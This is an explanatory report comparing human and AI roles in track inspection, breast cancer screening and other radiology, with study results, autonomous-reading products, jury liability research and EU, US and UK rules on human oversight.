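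American railroads could already add automated inspection to the visual inspections that federal rules require. In April 2025 their trade group, the Association of American Railroads, asked the safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, to let them cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, according to the agency's decision letter (2025). The group cited long tests by two railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the group's claim that safety improved in these tests even with visual inspections only twice a month.

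Opponents doubt that the machines can replace people. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), senators warned against relying too heavily on technology and noted that freight railroads' derailment rate had fallen by 18% the year before. A track worker quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposes the change, listed defects that the inspection car can't detect, including washouts, defective ties and missing fasteners.

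Neither side's figures settle the question. The railroads' tests added automated inspections and removed human ones at the same time, so safety could have improved because of the first change and in spite of the second. In that case, keeping all the human inspections would have been safer still. The fall in derailments doesn't show what would happen with fewer visual inspections either, and a single year's rate can change for many reasons.

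The risk lies in the defects on the worker's list, which only people can see. If such a defect appears at a random time and the next inspector finds it, it goes unnoticed on average for less than two days with two evenly spaced inspections a week, three and a half days with one a week, and more than seven days with two a month. Automated inspection can't shorten this wait for defects it doesn't detect.

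In December 2025 the regulator approved a five-year waiver that lets railroads drop one of the two weekly visual inspections, a smaller cut than they had requested. The waiver has a dozen conditions, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*. For example, railroads must name the stretches of line it will cover in advance and can't change them for a year. Railway Age reports that they must also collect and share data, which the regulator says will help it judge the benefits and drawbacks. Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* reports that CSX, a large freight railroad, planned to start using the waiver on parts of its network on 1 July 2026.

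The waiver mainly lets railroads do visual inspections less often. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced it as a way to "complement" visual inspections with technology, but railroads could already do that. The waiver's safety depends on whether automated inspections prevent more accidents than the visual inspections they replace would have.

### How people find out what they missed

Breast screening programmes learn about many of their misses from interval cancers and later screens. This feedback comes from real cancers but can take three years. Planted cancers would give faster feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted images in a screening task and found no higher sensitivity than with double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it needs a second person for every image.

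Airports, by contrast, get quick feedback from artificial threats but almost none from real ones, because a passenger who carries a knife onto a plane by mistake may never notice it. Airports can search a random sample of bags that screeners cleared, but bombs are so rare that even thousands of searches would probably find none. Airports therefore need projected threats and covert tests to be realistic.

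A weld inspector may learn of a missed crack when a later inspection finds it or the part fails. If the factory or airline has kept the earlier scan, experts can review it, as radiologists do after an interval cancer. Like radiologists, they have difficulty telling whether the flaw was visible then or has grown since.

On railways, human and automated inspections of the same track can each reveal defects that the other missed. If an inspector finds badly spaced rails the day after a measuring car passed over them, the car probably missed the defect. Fewer visual inspections mean fewer chances to catch the car's errors. To judge the waiver well, the regulator would need some stretches of track that people still inspect twice a week and machines also inspect.

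## Which division of work between human and AI makes the fewest errors?

No division of work reduces every kind of error, and each can add a new kind. The kind it adds depends on which images people see and whether they already know the AI's result.

| Design | Error it reduces | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | Cancers that the first reader missed and the AI flags | Cancers that only a second person would have found |
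| AI as extra reader | Cancers that both human readers missed | Recalls of healthy women after AI false alarms |
| Triage | False alarms by second readers on low-scoring images | Cancers with low scores that the remaining readers, if any, miss |
| Alert after the human has decided | Cancers that the reader has just cleared | Recalls after false alerts, and less careful reading if people count on the alert |
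| Referral of uncertain cases | Human errors on images where the AI is reliable | Confident AI errors that no person sees |

Most studies test one division of work with one AI in one screening programme, so if two studies get different results, the cause could be the division of work, the AI, its threshold or the women screened.

### Seventeen ways to use one AI

GEMINI, a study in the Grampian region of Scotland, avoids much of this problem. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 designs using the same women and the same commercial AI, Mia. They tested one design live and worked out the results of the others from the recorded decisions.

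The study covers 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended screening between February and October 2023. A software fault kept the mammograms of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and another 1,260 women had types of examination that it cannot read.

Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. They found 106 cancers. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Seven of these cancers were invasive. The other four were in situ, three of them high-grade.

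This extra read led to five recalls for every additional cancer found, compared with about 15 in the German third-reader study. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's alarms, over half of them because an earlier mammogram looked much the same. About nine in ten reviews took a minute or less.

Some of the 11 cancers might have been found without the AI. Four of the mammograms had already gone to arbitration, so a human reader had been suspicious before the AI's result was used. The senior readers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes, and no comparison group reviewed mammograms a second time without AI marks.

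The 17 designs combine two basic ideas, the extra read and triage in which the AI sometimes replaces the second reader. The table compares six of the designs with ordinary double reading.

| Design | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra read, as used live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra read, higher threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
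| AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both clear the woman | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The row above plus the live extra read (the study's main design) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| The same combination with higher thresholds for both parts | +8.5% | −5.6% | −36% |

The effects of triage and the extra read are additive. In the main design, triage removes 12.2% of recalls and the extra read adds 11.3%, so the recall rate hardly changes. But the two steps affect different women. Triage removes about 60 recalls in which only the second reader had flagged the mammogram, and the first reader and the AI had both cleared it. None of these had led to a cancer diagnosis. The extra read adds 55 recalls, which led to 11 cancer diagnoses.

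The third design saves the most reading but keeps more of the false alarms. If the AI and the first reader both flag a woman for recall, no second human reader can disagree and send the case to arbitration.

A higher threshold lets the AI clear more women, which saves second readings but raises the risk of clearing a woman with cancer. In the last row, this misses one cancer that ordinary double reading found, and the extra read finds one fewer cancer.

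The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each extra alarm. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three.

De Vries and colleagues describe the main design as superior to double reading for cancer detection. But an extra read can only increase the number of cancers found, so the size of the gain is what matters. With only 11 more found, the true gain could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000 women. The triage results also depend on first readers making the same decisions when they know that often no second person will look. Without three years of follow-up, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whose alarms the senior readers dismissed had cancer.

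### Why does the pooled evidence show no gain?

Other programmes, such as those in the MASAI trial and PRAIM, have also found more cancers with AI. But Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations and found no overall change in cancer detection. In their results, a ratio of 1 means the design with AI did the same as the usual reading.

| What the AI did | Studies | Cancers found (95% confidence interval) | Women recalled (95% confidence interval) |
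|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Replaced one reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Showed marks during reading | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| All designs | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

The results appear to conflict mainly because nine of the 13 studies simulated screening using old mammograms. The other four used AI in live screening, and all found more cancers, by 4%, 20%, 25% and 54%. Of the nine simulations, six found fewer, by up to 9%, and one found the same number.

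Simulations tend to undercount the gains from AI, because the records usually contain no diagnosis for a cancer that both original readers missed. They do count the loss when the AI misses a cancer that the second reader found. Simulations also leave out tumours that readers would notice only because the AI marked them.

An AI design found more cancers in only two simulations, and both comparisons favored it. One was against a single radiologist, and the other used the same mammograms to choose the threshold and to measure the results.

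The triage studies report similar results for detection, partly because most of them set their thresholds to preserve it. MASAI is the exception, with a 20% gain in detection in the early results that Sossavi and colleagues used. Its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, and a human still read every mammogram.

The two live studies with the largest gains compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes could have contributed. A ratio of 1.01 is probably too pessimistic an estimate for live use, but the four live studies differ too much for their average to replace it.

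Triage reduced recalls by 11% on average, and most triage designs cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%. In some designs, no person read the lowest-scoring images, which can miss cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation with 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which triage cut human reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

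When the AI replaced one reader, the change in recalls ranged from −20% to +90%, according to Sossavi and colleagues, although the largest fall among the six results they pooled is about 7%. The 90% rise comes from a German simulation that counted a woman as recalled if either the radiologist or the AI flagged her. It left out the consensus conference, which would have dismissed many of those alarms.

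The AI's threshold explains much of the remaining variation. In a Danish simulation with 257,671 examinations, an AI set to match human sensitivity raised recalls by 25% and found 4% fewer cancers. When the threshold was set to match human specificity, recalls stayed the same, but detected cancers fell by 11%.

Replacing a reader with AI can also shift work to arbitration. In an Australian simulation, arbitrations rose by 305%, or about 15 more for every 100 women. The programme would save 100 readings on those women, but if an arbitration takes as long as five readings, as the NHS arbitration study assumed, the extra arbitrations would use up three-quarters of that saving. A higher threshold limited the rise in arbitrations to 113%.

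### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Many triage schemes use the AI's score to decide how many people read an image. A method called learning to defer instead gives each case to the AI or a human, depending on which is likely to make the better decision. It uses past cases for which the AI's score, the human verdict and the true diagnosis are known. For each range of scores, it compares the AI's errors with the human's and gives future cases in that range to whichever did better.

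The programme first has to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Suppose it counts one missed cancer as 50 false alarms:

cost = 50 × missed cancers + false alarms

In this invented example, an AI scores 10,000 past mammograms, 70 of them from patients with cancer. It clears every patient with a low or middle score and recalls every patient with a high one.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | AI: missed / false alarms | Human: missed / false alarms | Cost, AI / human |
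|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 140 | **100** / 190 |
| Middle | 2,800 | 28 | 28 / 0 | 7 / 140 | 1,400 / **490** |
| High | 200 | 40 | 0 / 160 | 8 / 60 | **160** / 460 |

The AI should decide the mammograms it scores low or high, and a person should decide the ones in the middle. Together they miss 9 cancers and raise 300 false alarms, while the person alone misses 16 cancers and raises 340 false alarms. The person also reads only 2,800 mammograms when working with the AI.

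The thresholds depend on how many false alarms a missed cancer counts as. If it counted as 200, the person would have to read the low-scoring images too, because finding one more cancer there would justify 140 false alarms.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a simpler version, called decision referral, with German mammograms. They used one set of mammograms to choose two thresholds for the AI's score. 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. The AI cleared everyone below the lower threshold and flagged everyone above the upper one, and the radiologist's original verdict decided the rest. They then tested this on 82,851 mammograms from two other screening sites.

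| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination was more accurate than either the radiologist or the AI alone, so it achieved complementarity in this simulation. The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall but very accurate on the images with extreme scores (AUC 0.98). It correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a radiologist.

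One pair of thresholds cleared 74% of mammograms and raised specificity to 95.9%, with sensitivity about the same as one radiologist's. Another pair cleared 45% and raised sensitivity to 91.8%, but specificity fell to 92.6%.

These results don't show that decision referral is better than double reading. The data included only cancers that the programme had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study.

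Later simulations addressed the first problem. A study summarised by Vara (2026) included 2,396 interval cancers and estimated that decision referral would raise the German programme's sensitivity from 59.7% to 63.6%. Another, cited by Sossavi and colleagues, used nearly 1.9 million examinations from Britain, Germany and Sweden and estimated that 8.3% more cancers would be detected with 84% less reading.

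When PRAIM put Vara's software into live use, radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. They also accepted only about half of its alerts, whereas the 2022 simulation had assumed they would accept them all. PRAIM is therefore much stronger evidence for using the AI to alert radiologists than for letting it clear mammograms without a radiologist.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to use an AI's verdict and when to defer to clinicians. This can work better than relying on the AI's confidence alone, because clinicians may also do badly on cases where the AI's confidence is low. On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, a more demanding comparison than one radiologist, while missing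 the same share of cancers. It also cut clinicians' work by 66%. But the results came from stored images, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the settings as hypothetical.

The amount of work that deferral saves varies widely between tasks. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which builds on the idea behind CoDoC, studied liver scarring. The AI was better at recognising early scarring, and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray AI already in use. It tried to predict when radiologists would disagree with the AI, so that they could check those cases, and estimated a saving of only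 4.8%.

The method for choosing which cases to defer also matters. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tested two methods on chest X-rays being checked for fluid around the lungs. Both reached the same accuracy score, but the one that accounted for the AI's uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%.

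All these systems rely on new cases resembling past ones. If a new mammography machine shifts the AI's scores, cancers that would have scored in the middle range could fall into the range that no human reads.

### Before or after the human verdict?

A radiologist who sees the AI's output from the start can read faster and raise fewer false alarms, but may also assume that an unmarked image is normal. In the English experiment on automation bias, readers with AI found far fewer of the cancers the AI had left unmarked than readers without it.

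If the AI's alarm appears only after the radiologist has cleared the image, it can't cause this error, because the radiologist has already searched and the alarm can only add a suspicion. Leibig and colleagues recommend this order for that reason. Its disadvantages are that the AI can't correct the radiologist's false alarms and the radiologist saves no time.

Late alerts also vary in how often they are right. In PRAIM, one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 122 in GEMINI. PRAIM's software selected only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, and the alert came after one radiologist's decision. GEMINI's AI flagged many more, and its alerts came after at least two people had read the mammogram. Reviewers who see 121 false alarms for each cancer might eventually stop checking alerts carefully.

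People might also search less carefully if they know that the AI will check their work, but GEMINI shows no sign of this. The two human readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. However, the rate may have been higher because the pandemic had delayed many women's screening, giving tumours more time to grow, and because the readers knew that researchers were studying them.

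A system can show some of the AI's output before the human reads the image and some after. PRAIM's software displayed the "normal" label before the radiologist read the mammogram and the alert afterwards. The early label is riskier because it could make a radiologist less careful, but screening found very few cancers among women with that label. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score first but were supposed to search the images before switching on its marks.

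Direct comparisons of the two orders in live screening are hard to find. The available evidence favours late alerts for avoiding missed cancers and early display for saving time and reducing false alarms.

### Using AI to choose who gets a better test

In all these designs, the human and the AI read the same mammogram, so neither can find a tumour that isn't visible on it. MRI finds many of these tumours, but it is too expensive and scarce to offer to everyone.

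ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used AI to choose which women should have a supplemental MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI, which members of the team developed. It combines estimates of a woman's underlying risk of breast cancer and the chance that her breast tissue hides a tumour with any suspicious signs in her mammogram.

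The final results appeared at the end of November 2026. The AI scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high risk (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The 1,315 who took part were randomly assigned either to be offered MRI or to have ordinary screening alone.

The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted cancers found too late, which they defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 26.1 of these cancers per 1,000 women who were not offered MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 who were. This amounts to roughly 17 women without the offer and three with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

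The size of the reduction may depend partly on how the trial defines a late cancer. In the interim results, MRI found 36 cancers in 559 women. Three had spread to the lymph nodes, and at least a quarter measured 17 millimetres or more. The final count of about three late cancers therefore seems to leave out some large tumours that the extra MRI found. Finding them then is still better than waiting for symptoms, but some were already past the size that the trial treats as late.

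The trial compared MRI with no MRI among women the AI had selected. The women it rated as low risk had just under 3 late cancers per 1,000, which is evidence that the AI selects well. MRI also found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that selected women with extremely dense breasts. The two trials took place in different populations, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

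In GEMINI, senior readers who took a second look found 8 cancers for every 1,000 women whose mammograms they reviewed, one-eighth of the rate in ScreenTrustMRI. ScreenTrustMRI used a different AI and selected a smaller group of women, but a difference this large suggests that a better image often helps more than another opinion on the same image.

The programme's overall benefit depends on how many women accept. Only 34% of those invited joined the trial, and 84% of those assigned to MRI had the scan. At those rates, offering MRI to the 6.9% of women selected in the interim study would find about 1.3 extra cancers per 1,000 women with normal mammograms, close to the gains in MASAI and GEMINI. It would find about 4.4 per 1,000 if every selected woman had the scan and the women who declined in the trial had the same risk as those who were scanned.

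MRI adds false alarms too. It showed something suspicious in 95 of the 559 women. Of these, 36 had cancer, 35 had a biopsy that found none, and 24 needed further MRI scans because doctors could not find the spot to biopsy.

The trial did not show whether MRI prevents deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Researchers have not yet studied whether this use of MRI is cost-effective, and regulators have not approved the AI for use in clinics. Salim and colleagues plan to have radiologists re-read the original mammograms of women with very high scores to learn how many of the cancers only MRI could have found and how many a radiologist could have found with a second look.

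## When is it safer to let the AI decide without a human?

A radiologist who oversees an AI can catch its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Where wrong overrulings outnumber right ones, letting the AI decide alone leads to fewer errors.

The main argument for autonomous reading, in which the AI's output is final and no person looks at the image, is that people can make results worse by overruling the AI when it is right. In four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, people overruled the AI wrongly more often than correctly. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But in breast screening, correct overrulings can outnumber wrong ones. At the two London centres, arbitrators overruled the AI's alarms correctly about 25 times for each time they did so wrongly.

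The argument also assumes that all errors are equally bad, that the AI will stay as accurate as it was in the test, and that the radiologist contributes only a verdict.

### A model with radiologists as advisers

Researchers simulated the AI's advice in all four of those clinical studies. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence because it used a working model. Doctors often inject a contrast agent during an MRI scan, which makes some tumours light up, but some patients can't have it because of an allergy or kidney disease. The study tested whether 11 British radiologists and an AI could tell from scans without contrast whether a tumour would light up. Each radiologist judged 100 cases alone, then judged them again within the same week with the AI's prediction. The tumour lit up with contrast in half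 of the cases.

| Who decides | Who advises | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Nobody | 69.8% |
| Radiologist | AI | 74.3% |
| AI | Nobody | 82.4% |
| AI | Radiologist | 84.1% |

Giving the radiologists the last word added errors in this task. With the AI's help, they made about 26 errors per 100 cases, compared with about 18 for the AI alone, so when their final answer differed from the AI's, it was wrong more often than right.

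In the arrangement in the last row, the radiologist doesn't make the final decision and can't veto it. The radiologist gives a yes or no and a confidence from 1 to 10, and a fixed rule adds this opinion to the AI's estimate only when that estimate is uncertain. Ruffle and colleagues used cases with known answers to choose the weight of the radiologist's opinion and how uncertain the AI's estimate had to be, then tested the rule on other cases. They combined the opinions afterwards by computer, so nobody has tried this arrangement on patients.

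The radiologists' advice mainly reduced false alarms. The AI's specificity rose from 72.7% to 77.9%, while its sensitivity fell from 92.0% to 91.0%. In 200 cases, that is about five fewer false alarms and one more miss. The improvement over the AI alone may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for balanced accuracy largely overlap (77.4% to 87.4% for the AI alone and 79.1% to 89.1% with advice).

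The AI working alone gave all its wrong predictions the highest possible confidence on the study's ten-point scale. Calling in a person only when the AI is unsure can therefore miss its errors.

The task also suited the AI unusually well. Its developers had trained it on scans from 9,980 patients to make exactly this prediction, which radiologists normally don't need to make because they can look at the scan with contrast. The gap between the AI and radiologists may be much smaller in ordinary diagnosis.

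### Leaving normal mammograms unread

Autonomous reading in breast screening would start with the mammograms that look least suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI labelled normal. After adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% higher when people read every mammogram. The AI group's recall rate would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

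If radiologists had not read the mammograms labelled normal, the AI group would have lost 20 cancers that they found on those images. The safety-net alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but these don't offset the 20 lost cancers, because a programme could use the alerts and still have people read every mammogram. The lost cancers should be weighed against the 1,885 false alarms and about 310,000 readings that the programme would avoid by not having people read these images.

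By that count, reading the "normal" mammograms caused about 94 false alarms for each cancer it found. A programme that considers a missed cancer worse than 94 unnecessary recalls would keep reading them, unless it had a better use for the radiologists' time. Most of these recalls were relatively mild false alarms, since few of the women needed a biopsy:

| Mammograms the AI labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
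|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the consensus conference | 8,032 | 5,454 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Results from the control group, where neither radiologist could see the AI's label, suggest that the true loss could be larger. Radiologists in that group found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" mammograms, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers on these mammograms instead of 20. The label may have made radiologists less careful, although those in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women than those in the control group did, which counts against that explanation. The women were also not randomly assigned, and a difference between such small numbers could be due to chance.

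Even at the higher rate, the loss is only about 2% of the cancers that screening finds. PRAIM has yet to report interval cancers, but they wouldn't change this figure much, because if the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer, the radiologists' reading made no difference.

### Products that already work alone

In September 2026, Vara, whose software PRAIM tested, announced that its AI had received European certification to report mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. This was the first such certification for breast screening. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the AI does not classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

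In PRAIM's simulation, radiologists stopped reading the mammograms that the AI classed as normal, but two radiologists still read each of the rest. The simulation therefore doesn't cover a programme that also drops the second reader for the remaining mammograms.

Autonomous reading of chest X-rays came earlier. Oxipit's ChestLink received clearance in the European Union in 2022, as *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, published in 2023. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, but also 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding.

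ChestLink would therefore have saved radiologists from reading only about 8% of the X-rays, and one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. The radiologists' original reports noted an abnormality in only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, though a report may leave out findings the doctor already knows about or considers unimportant.

The United States authorised an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, IDx-DR, in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina taken in ordinary doctors' offices and decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In the trial behind the authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, it flagged 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly passed 91% of the others. The trial compared the AI with expert grading of more detailed images, not with a person checking the AI's output, so it can't show that the AI was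 safer alone. But many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so their realistic alternative may be no examination.

With all three products, a doctor still examines the people whom the AI flags, so the AI decides alone only when it finds that someone doesn't need a doctor's attention. This fits the evidence from breast screening, where human readers help dismiss false alarms but find very few cancers among the images an AI rates as most normal.

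### General-purpose models on radiology tests

Chatbots and other general-purpose models can also interpret scans, and they have improved quickly. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India published Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

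The 2026 version of the test has 200 cases, and the most accurate of the 16 models now nearly matches the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns 10 points, a confident wrong answer loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that was fully confident on every case and right on 120 would score 400, while one that was fully confident and right on 100 and declined the other 100 would score 1,000.

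By this measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. This is a serious weakness for autonomous reading, because a system working alone must recognise which cases to pass to a person. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising them, though it was not the most accurate model.

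A right answer also doesn't prove that a model has read the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) separated correct answers that relied on the X-ray from those that did not, in models that take both images and text. The study's three radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions. A model that gets answers from the wording of the questions could score well on a test and still be unsafe with patients, whose X-rays come without such clues.

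### What would patients lose?

Average accuracy can hide rare but serious mistakes. An AI might miss fewer cancers than a radiologist overall and still miss a large tumour that any radiologist would have noticed. If no human looks at the image, nobody will catch the mistake until the patient has symptoms or returns for her next screen.

Distribution shift is also harder to notice when nobody reads the images. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in each site's mammography equipment and daily signs of the AI's performance. That should catch a new machine that suddenly doubles the share of mammograms the AI clears, but it may miss the problem if the AI clears the usual share and has started to miss one kind of cancer.

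Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would reliably reveal a rise in the AI's misses only if the sample were very large. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, 10,000 cleared mammograms contain about two cancers that radiologists would find. If the AI's misses doubled, the sample would contain about five, but even without any increase, five or more would turn up by chance about one time in 12. A programme would learn more from planting known cancers among the mammograms the AI reads and from following up interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

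Human review protects patients only if the reviewer actually checks the AI's results. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, tells Knowable Magazine that she would speak to a radiologist who accepted 99 of 100 results from an AI known to be 95% accurate. That radiologist could correct at most one of the AI's five errors and would let at least four through.

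Patients may want a person involved even if the AI makes fewer errors alone. In a survey of Dutch women (Ongena et al., 2021), most did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Almost nobody declined to take part in the MASAI trial, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how women would feel about AI reading alone. A programme could let women ask for a human reader, but it would have to tell them beforehand that AI might otherwise read their mammogram alone.

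Who answers for a mistake also matters. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that clinicians can't justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand. This problem arises when a radiologist signs off on an AI's verdict as well as when the AI works alone. Keeping a human in the process provides someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had little chance of preventing the error.

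### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI affects blame. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had also missed it, and in others the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

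| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The participants read a short description and decided alone, while real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. Still, radiologists have reason to worry about how jurors would judge them for dismissing an alarm. An unnecessary scan seldom leads to a lawsuit, so the safest choice for the radiologist may be to accept the alarm, as two radiologists in the brain aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to do.

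In the London arbitration study, arbitrators overruled the AI for 2,400 women. If fear of lawsuits had led them to recall a random tenth of these women, they would have recalled about nine who had cancer or would develop it within 39 months, and about 231 who neither had it nor would develop it in that time.

Oversight would then lose much of its value, because its main benefit in breast screening is removing false alarms. Letting the AI clear normal images alone would not solve this, since people would still have to judge the alarms. Hospitals could help by recording why radiologists dismiss alarms and how often the AI's alarms are false.

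When an AI clears an image alone, a patient has no radiologist to sue and would have to pursue the hospital or the manufacturer. A revised EU directive on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### What the law allows

In the European Union, a CE mark lets a company sell a medical device for a stated use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, such as Vara's. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them.

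This duty does not require a person to check every result. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match. A mammography AI might therefore have enough oversight if people set its threshold, monitor its results and can switch it off.

The duty was not yet in force for medical devices at the end of 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 applies it to them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

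A CE mark also doesn't oblige a screening programme to adopt the certified use. In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram under a binding national guideline, so leaving some unread by a radiologist would require changing the rules.

American rules are stricter for mammograms than for photographs of the retina. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a qualified physician has to interpret every mammogram. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine, but many of them only help a person read the images. Another such aid, which the agency cleared in September 2026, detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

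Software that writes the radiologist's report would go further. The FDA has granted "breakthrough" status to two such products, one from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the product. Both products write drafts for a radiologist to approve or correct, but a radiologist who approves nearly every draft unchanged would provide little real oversight.

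In Britain, regulations from 2017 require hospitals to ensure that someone they have authorised evaluates each medical X-ray and that the result is recorded. England's breast screening programme also requires two readers, and a person looks at every mammogram even in the EDITH trial.
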